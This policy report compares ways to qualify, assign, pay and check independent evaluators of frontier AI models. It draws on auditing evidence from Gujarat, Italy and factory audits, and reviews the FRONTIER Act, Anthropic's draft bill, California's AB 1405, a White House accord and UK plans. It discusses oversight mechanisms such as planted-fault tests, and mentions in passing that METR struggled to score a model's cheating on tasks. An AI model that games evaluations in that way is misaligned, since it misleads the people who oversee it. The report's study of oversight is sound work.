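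American firms have also grown by merging with each other. Kitto (2019), in *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency and Audit Market Competition*, found that when small and mid-sized firms in the same local market merged, they spent fewer hours on each audit with no sign of lower quality. They also attracted larger clients. Each merger slightly raises the concentration index, but it may give a large company a fifth firm to consider. Small AI evaluators with different specialties might benefit in the same way from merging or bidding for work together, so a licensing law should allow both.

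## Environmental auditors in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays

Accountants and payment card assessors are officially approved, but their clients still choose and pay them. Almost everyone in those trades works this way, so it is hard to tell how much the arrangement distorts their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of a group of industrial plants, without changing the auditors' certification. The researchers picked the plants at random, so their evidence is stronger than any available on CREST's exams or the 150-hour rule.

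### Certified auditors, false readings

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that appeared strict. Each audit team had four members with relevant science or engineering degrees, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, had to recertify the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

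But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. A proper audit, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

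- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

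Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false "compliant" readings) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

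The new system cut false readings by about 80%. Under the old system, 44.3% of readings were over the limit when measured again, but auditors reported only 15.5%, about a third of the true number. Under the new one, they reported about six in seven of the readings that were over the limit. Detection and reporting probably both improved, since an auditor who invents a reading has not looked for a problem.

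The false readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the readings auditors reported under the old system fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. This difference ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were cleaning up just enough to pass.

The certified audit firms had been able to report accurately all along, so the improvement under the new system did not come simply from better auditors moving to it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems, those from plants under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

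### Cleaner plants, up to a point

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28% and describes it as a cut in both air and water pollution, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

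The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The likely reason is that the board punished large violations far more often than small ones. It issued a closure warning or had a plant's utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate reports on AI models would similarly change little if no one acted on them.

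### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If only pay rose, an auditor could pocket the extra money and keep inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would weigh the risk of repeat measurements against the business gained from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

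The bonus came a year later, so its effect is easier to see. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, apparently because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, and the other plants showed no similar jump. This suggests that even after the first three changes, auditors had still been under-reporting pollution. But every auditor under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that affected them at the start of 2010 could have caused the jump.

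Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat measurements also helped. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one plant under the old system became more accurate at other such plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their municipalities' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw but left the auditors' duties and the rules on their pay unchanged. Municipalities switched when their current auditor's term ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare early switchers with later ones. The draw raised municipalities' net budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%.

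The draw also changed who did the work, since almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list. But budgets improved even in larger municipalities, where the law allowed only auditors with municipal experience. Because the draw ended nearly all reappointments, auditors no longer had to please a mayor to get a second term. The study measured the state of municipal finances, not the accuracy of audit reports, so it supports the Gujarat result only indirectly.

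### What governments kept

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, after waiting three years for court approval. Software now picks the auditor, so officials can't steer a plant towards a friendly one. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the trial, found that the board had still not introduced repeat measurements on site, the most direct check on accuracy. Its officials read the auditors' reports instead. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, though it suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have stood in the way.

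Neither Gujarat nor Italy kept the whole reform. In Italy, the audited municipalities pushed for a change, and in 2019 the large ones won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

India has since combined random assignment with a national credential. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require environmental auditors to be certified, registered and assigned to projects at random. Candidates qualify through a national exam or, for a limited period, through past experience, which makes it easier for existing auditors to qualify. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. The agency in charge must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating their measurements.

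### Training and payment among factory auditors

The Gujarat trial could not show whether more training would have helped, because every auditor in it was certified. Some evidence comes from research on the auditors that clothing brands and other buyers send to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, underpayment and fire hazards. These checks can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

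Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory and allowed for other differences, such as the number of auditors. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
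|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more in-house course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

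Teams with longer-serving members also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before.

Auditors with specific training reported more violations, while those with more general education did not, which fits the disappointing results of the accountants' 150-hour rule. Who paid for the audit also mattered about as much to the number of violations reported as four extra training courses.

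These are correlations, because nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random. If buyers tended to pay for an audit themselves when they suspected trouble, those audits would record more violations even if payment had no influence on the auditor. Interviews suggested that buyers did not decide this way, and that the company chose its teams mostly by language and availability. Short and colleagues still could not rule out such explanations, and they call for randomised experiments.

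The true number of violations is also unknown because the data include no repeat inspections. A team that records more violations may be better at finding them, more willing to report them or just fussier. The Gujarat trial could separate accuracy from fussiness because it had a second reading to compare with the first.

### Using the changes for frontier AI

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that in most outside audits of algorithms, the audited company still pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. Some of the four changes are harder than others to apply to frontier models.

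Pooled payment is the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. Developers could pay a compulsory levy, as listed companies do for the PCAOB, and a public body could pay evaluators a fixed fee that covers staff and computing time. A fixed fee would also keep payment independent of the results, a condition Brundage and colleagues endorse. But pooled payment would do little for an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees from developers but depends on them for access. Gujarat's plants had to accept the auditor they were assigned, and India's new rules let auditors on government assignments enter a site, take samples and see relevant documents. A law on AI evaluators would need to give them a similar right of access to models.

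Random assignment needs a large pool. Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants, and 42 firms were auditing plants in the first year of the Gujarat trial. If only two evaluators can test a model's knowledge of pathogens, each can expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon. Random assignment also doesn't take into account who is best suited to the job. According to a later summary of the Italian research, the benefits were larger when the auditor had more expertise, so Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between independence and knowledge.

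A regulator could choose the evaluator instead. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay for the audits. Having an outside body choose takes the decision away from the developer without requiring a large pool of evaluators, but developers could then lobby that body. Publishing the reasons for each appointment would make that harder. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to a group of auditors with different interests, none of them selected by the developer. That would be safer than relying on one evaluator but would occupy more of the few specialists available. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few to do the work.

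Repeat measurement works well for pollution because the limit is fixed, the instruments are standard and a second sample is cheap. There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a frontier AI model is. Two honest evaluators could estimate very different time horizons for the same model if they score its cheating differently, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing would reward them for guessing each other's methods.

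Models are easier to recheck than plants in one respect, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the evaluator tested. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests with the same settings, or just rescore a fifth of the transcripts. This would expose invented results and careless scoring, but not a poor choice of test.

The second team also has to be different enough from the first to notice what it missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks will probably share its blind spots. The same risk arises if two evaluation teams rely on the same AI tools. If each team misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

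chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each team misses 20% of faults independently, both miss 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%.

An accuracy bonus is practical only where someone knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random to see whether the monitor reports it. An overseer of AI testing could have a developer occasionally send an evaluator a model with a planted fault, as if it were an ordinary job. Unlike an announced exam, this would measure how hard evaluators work when they don't know anyone is checking. The developer would have to keep the secret, and each trial would take time the evaluator could have spent on a real model.

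## American proposals to license, register or simply hire AI evaluators

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced in July 2026, is the most detailed American plan for AI evaluators. It would create a licence for them but let each developer choose its own evaluator, as Gujarat's plants once chose their auditors. Other proposals would require less of evaluators. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would only require them to register, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors but have not said who would qualify.

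The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the draft, credits researchers and civil society groups with helping to improve it.

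LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. The House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

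### Licensed and unlicensed auditors

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It sorts them by size, based on the combined revenue and AI spending of each company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
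| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who examines it | An auditor, who needs no licence | The same kind of auditor, plus a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
| What they examine | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Also whether the framework and the developer's handling of risk are good enough |
| How often | Once a year | The IVO reports at least every six months |

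A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The unlicensed auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.

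No official checks the auditor's competence beforehand, and a firm without experts of its own could arguably qualify by having hired some for an earlier job. A developer could also pass its audit by following its own framework, even if that framework is weak. The bill limits that problem by making developers publish their frameworks and having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for them.

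The department could use regulations to raise the thresholds for coverage but not to lower them. If companies learn to build dangerous models with less computing power or money, only Congress could extend the law to them.

### Getting and losing a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

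- the benchmarks, tools and methods it would use to assess a developer
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- which subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach an acceptable level of safety.

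The bill defines that level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate this. METR could not get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and an IVO would have the much harder task of weighing, for example, a small chance of a deadly epidemic against faster medical research. Two skilled IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model was acceptable.

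Under the bill, an official would judge the applicant's plan, much as CREST's staff judge a testing firm's policies and procedures. The bill does not require an exam or a proficiency test, but the Under Secretary could add a practical test by regulation, for example one that uses models with planted faults.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
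- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fall short of the acceptable level.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its duties under the act.

An IVO that approved a developer whose model falls short could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a good incentive to report known faults, since it could lose its licence by staying silent. The incentive has no effect, though, if the fault is never exposed.

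The rule on obsolete methods would be hard to apply. Evaluators had to rebuild many of their tests when developers moved from chatbots to agents, and an official who applied the rule strictly might have revoked every licence at that point. Giving IVOs time to catch up would be more practical, but the bill does not mention temporary suspensions or licences limited to certain kinds of test, so the regulations might have to provide for both.

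Panels of experts would advise on granting and revoking licences. Many of the people who know enough to serve work for evaluators or developers, so a panel could end up deciding whether its members' competitors may enter the market. The bill leaves the procedures for forming the panels to the Under Secretary.

The scheme would also start slowly. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on a client. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027, and the department met its deadline for the rules and issued the first such licence six months later. Developers would then have until the end of February 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first regular report might not arrive until that August.

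### What happens after a report

An IVO would have far better access than METR had to Sol. The developer would have to show it unredacted records and let it examine systems and interview staff. Any security restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access.

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not block any conclusions first, as OpenAI could with METR's report on Sol.

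Each report would start a timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 days after the developer receives the report | The developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections |
| 7 days after that | The IVO gives its opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| 30 days after the developer receives the report | The developer sends the key findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

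If an IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The rule deals with a weakness of current evaluations, which can go out of date within weeks.

Developers would redact the public copies themselves, for example to protect trade secrets or security. They would have to explain each redaction, and federal or state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

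The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Such an assessment resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum number, so the Under Secretary could order none. If the Under Secretary told the developer to obtain the extra assessment, the developer would apparently choose the IVO for that one too.

The bill is much vaguer about whether a developer must fix the problems an IVO finds. The developer must respond to the recommendations, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could mean action by the developer or by the IVO.

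A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or withholding required reports. The maximum daily fine is about a fifth of average daily revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and less than two minutes of revenue for a company that makes $300 billion a year.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model with an emergency order. Violating the order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

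Serious but less urgent faults would fall between these two responses. Gujarat's plants did little about pollution slightly over the limit because the regulator rarely punished it. Developers might also do little about an IVO's milder criticisms, unless publication embarrassed them into acting.

### Immunity from lawsuits

If a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed came to pass, a licensed IVO could be sued only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from an American law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, a person must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and despite an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

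A victim's family would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The family could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had considered any early request to dismiss the case, although those documents would probably contain the best evidence of misconduct. Anyone who lost only money or property could not sue at all, so a bank in Merrick's position would have no claim after a catastrophe even if the IVO had lied.

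Read literally, the immunity also depends oddly on the size of the loss. If few people were hurt, a careless IVO might still be sued over an attack that did $900 million of damage, but not over one that did $2 billion, because only the larger loss counts as catastrophic. Unlicensed auditors would get no immunity in either case.

The case for giving evaluators some protection from lawsuits is fairly strong. If an evaluator had a one in 1,000 chance each year of facing a $10 billion claim, insurance would cost at least $10 million a year, which a small non-profit could not pay. Without protection, the only applicants might be very large firms, or firms too poor to be worth suing.

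Congress could protect evaluators without removing nearly all their liability. If it capped claims at $50 million, the premium at the same odds would be about $50,000 a year plus the insurer's costs. Insurers would then have a reason to check evaluators' work and charge careless ones more. Under the bill, an IVO that did poor work would mainly risk its licence and reputation, and only officials, who might have few other IVOs to turn to, could revoke the licence.

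### Six developers and too few evaluators

Obernolte says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, very probably pass the upper thresholds. Nvidia has more than enough revenue, but it is mainly a chipmaker and may not have trained a large enough model or spent enough on AI development as the bill defines it. Microsoft and Amazon could also qualify through their own models. The low estimate below leaves out Nvidia, the middle one includes it, and the high one adds Microsoft and Amazon. All three leave out foreign companies, some of which might be covered.

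| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large developers | 5 | 6 | 8 | Assumption, as explained above |
| Regular IVO reports a year | 10 | 12 | 16 | The bill's minimum of two per developer |
| IVO opinions on developers' responses | 10 | 12 | 16 | One for each regular report |
| Person-years of work a year | 25 | 30 | 40 | Assumption: ten people work for three months on each report and opinion |

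The number of evaluators who could do this work depends on how the Under Secretary defines independence. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Transluce are possible applicants. A strict rule might bar anyone who accepts money or anything else of value from a developer. Irregular, which built cyber tests for Anthropic, would presumably be ineligible. METR takes no fees from developers but uses their models for free, so it might have to give up that access or ask for an exception. A looser rule might allow ordinary fees and free access if the evaluator disclosed them.

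If each of the five could spare 15 people but only one passed the strict rule, that IVO could write six reports a year, enough for three developers. The time limit would start for every developer once a single licensed IVO had room for one client, so the other three developers in the middle estimate would break the law because they had nobody to hire. If all five passed the looser rule, they would have 75 people, more than enough even for the high estimate.

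Staff numbers make the second case look better than it is, because most of the five groups are specialists. SecureBio, for example, tests models' biological knowledge, while an IVO has to judge a company's governance and its whole approach to catastrophic risk. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came closest to that job. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it, so a small group could contribute without meeting every licence requirement. But subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules, so a strict definition of independence would exclude them too.

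Large accounting and security firms could supply more staff, and they understand governance and controls. But many also sell AI advice, and some have partnerships with developers, so the Under Secretary would be under pressure to relax the independence rule as the first deadline approached.

The bill would require an annual report on the market for IVOs from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has studied the concentrated market for financial audits. GAO would count the IVOs, estimate whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to entry and judge how independent they were from the industry. Because GAO works for Congress, it could criticise the Commerce Department's licensing decisions more freely than an IVO could. On the timetable above, its first report would be due at about the same time as the first licence, so the second report would probably be the earliest useful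 one.

### Anthropic's draft and California's register

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order and defend it in court afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would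 rewrite it.

Registration would be quick to set up and would keep out very few evaluators. It could also make a stricter scheme easier to introduce later if the Commerce Department recorded which evaluator had tested which model. But some customers would probably mistake registration for approval.

The rule on payment would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring someone more lenient the following year. Random assignment removed that pressure in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its unlicensed auditors. It does not specify who pays IVOs, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding.

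Anthropic would itself be evaluated, so it has an interest in a scheme that lets developers choose their evaluators. It may also have good reasons to oppose a licence, such as the shortage of qualified applicants. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach would create any meaningful oversight.

California considered a similar register in AB 1405, which would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The agency would have published a list of auditors and given people a way to report misconduct. The state Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it does not appear to have become law before the two-year legislative session ended in August 2026.

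The channel for complaints was a sensible idea, since insiders exposed the cheating at KPMG and EY. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report safety incidents confidentially, but it has no similar channel for reporting a bad evaluator. States could perhaps fill that gap. The act would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers over outside audits, but a duty to enrol would fall on the auditors.

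### The White House accord

The accord is the only one of these arrangements already in effect. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and ensures the company fixes any problems.

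The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The White House then published several deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. No date is set for finishing the audits.

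The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will apply. An auditor hired in December might well help write those standards in January and then have to judge its own work. Four weeks is also very little time to find an auditor, so companies may choose whoever already works for them.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the security assessment firm Schellman, similarly criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls might not judge them objectively, and that customers might read a favourable report with a narrow scope as approval of the whole system.

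Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would probably bring it business and exclude some of its competitors. Three days later, another working auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

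Self-interest does not make the criticism wrong, and the accord does leave those questions open. Some of Desai's proposals would help readers even without a formal credential. For example, a report is more useful if it states what the assessor left out. Desai also accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and that expensive assessments could shut out small developers.

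Private organisations are already issuing their own certificates. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA (the accountants' institute) and a company called AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 report, which only a licensed accountant can sign, with a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. If large customers start demanding the combined package, a little more AI work will require a licensed accountant, without a vote in Congress.

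### An AI version of FINRA

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, tests brokers before they may deal with the public, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them. Member firms fund it through fees, and the SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

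FINRA regulates brokers, not the outside auditors they hire. A similar body for AI could test models with its own staff. Developers would then no longer choose their evaluators, and a separate licence for evaluators might be unnecessary. The body could also pay enough to compete with developers for specialists, which government agencies find difficult.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on independence. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so most provide only a small share of its income. If six AI developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its income. They would also employ many of the people best qualified to write its rules. FINRA has power over its members because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. If membership of the AI body were voluntary, a developer could leave after a bad result.

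The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes a single testing body as one of several options under discussion, along with licensed verifiers and direct government approval. It warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A testing body controlled by developers could deliberately keep its scope just as narrow, testing thoroughly for a few risks and leaving out those that would delay a release.

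### Who selects, pays and checks

The table compares the proposals. The last row assumes that Hassabis's body would follow FINRA closely and do its own testing.

| Design | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who checks the evaluator? | What follows a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: licensed IVO | The developer, from those with a licence | Not stated, but presumably the developer | The Under Secretary, who can order a second assessment | The developer responds within 14 days; the government can suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
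| FRONTIER Act: unlicensed auditor | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Nobody routinely | The developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Anthropic's draft | Presumably the developer | The developer may, whatever the result | The Commerce Department keeps a register | The government can ask a court to block the model if the risk is imminent |
| AB 1405 | Presumably the company under audit | Presumably the same company | A state agency keeps a list and receives complaints | Enrolment by itself would change nothing |
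| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody | A committee of the company's board sees that it fixes the problem |
| A body like FINRA | The body uses its own staff | All members, through fees | A government agency | A fine or expulsion |

The FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions do the most to get bad news to the government, because the IVO has a right of access and the developer cannot edit its report before the government sees it. Those two rules would help even if licensing did not make evaluators more skilled. Congress could extend the reporting rule to the act's unlicensed auditors, who already have a right of access but deliver their reports to the developer.

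Supporters of the act expect competition to improve verifiers' work. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition encourages firms to offer what their customers want, but an IVO's customers are the developers. It could win their business with better tests or by being easier to satisfy. The act's minimum standards and the threat of losing a licence would limit such leniency, provided the Under Secretary had enough staff to notice it. The bill charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of their own registration, but creates no similar levy to pay for supervising IVOs.

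A small amendment could transfer the choice of IVO to the Under Secretary, who would assign one from the licensed list. The registration fee that developers already pay could be raised to cover the IVO's work. While only one or two IVOs were suitable, the department would have almost no choice, so it might start by assigning IVOs only for the second assessments it orders to check the first.

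## British and European plans for qualified AI evaluators

American legislators are debating whether evaluators need a licence, while the British government first considered whether to approve the people who check AI systems, the methods they use or the firms they work for. The European Union already has a code that sets out when developers should bring in outside evaluators, but has been slower to decide who qualifies.

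### The British roadmap's three routes

The UK government uses the term "AI assurance" for any work that measures whether an AI system is trustworthy and does what it should. Its September 2025 roadmap compared three ways to improve that work.

| Route | What the government liked | What worried it |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | Firms could show that their staff are skilled, and newcomers would have a recognised career path | Good courses are scarce, and it is hard to say where the profession begins and ends |
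| Certify testing processes, such as a check for bias | Customers would get more consistent work from different firms | Certificates are slow, costly and hard to update, and could suggest agreement on methods where there is none |
| Accredit firms | Buyers could look up approved firms, and other countries might recognise them | There are few standards to apply, and firms offer very different services |

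The government chose to start with individuals because it expected this route to do the most for quality and growth in the near term. It considered the other two routes promising but thought the market too young to benefit fully from them. Starting with individuals was difficult because skills and training were in short supply. Assurance firms told officials that they struggled to hire people with the right mix of skills, and they relied on training their own staff because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. The government also thought it too early to set up a regulated professional body. It wanted a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first, then a certificate or register, perhaps beginning with AI auditors.

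Its evidence on cost and delay came from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. In a 2021 survey, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms had opted out because of the cost.

That is only partly relevant to AI testing, because a Common Criteria certificate covers a product that its maker will soon replace, while a certified testing process could be used on hundreds of jobs. The cost per job might therefore be modest for a large firm, though not for a group that does three evaluations a year. Delay is the more serious problem. If a testing method stays useful for 18 months and certification takes six months to a year, the method is certified for only the last six to twelve months of its useful life.

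The roadmap covers far more than frontier models. The government counted over 524 companies in the British assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. Much of their work, such as checking whether a recruitment tool is biased, is unrelated to frontier models. Someone could earn a general certificate in AI auditing without ever testing whether a model can break into a network. The roadmap leaves research on the security risks of advanced AI largely to the AI Security Institute, although it also announces an £11 million fund for new ways to assess highly capable systems.

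The roadmap is also an economic plan. The government hopes that the AI assurance industry will grow from about £1 billion a year in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, and that more trust will lead more businesses to adopt AI. Certifying testers could achieve both aims by raising customers' confidence, even if the testers found no more faults than before.

### The consortium's first year

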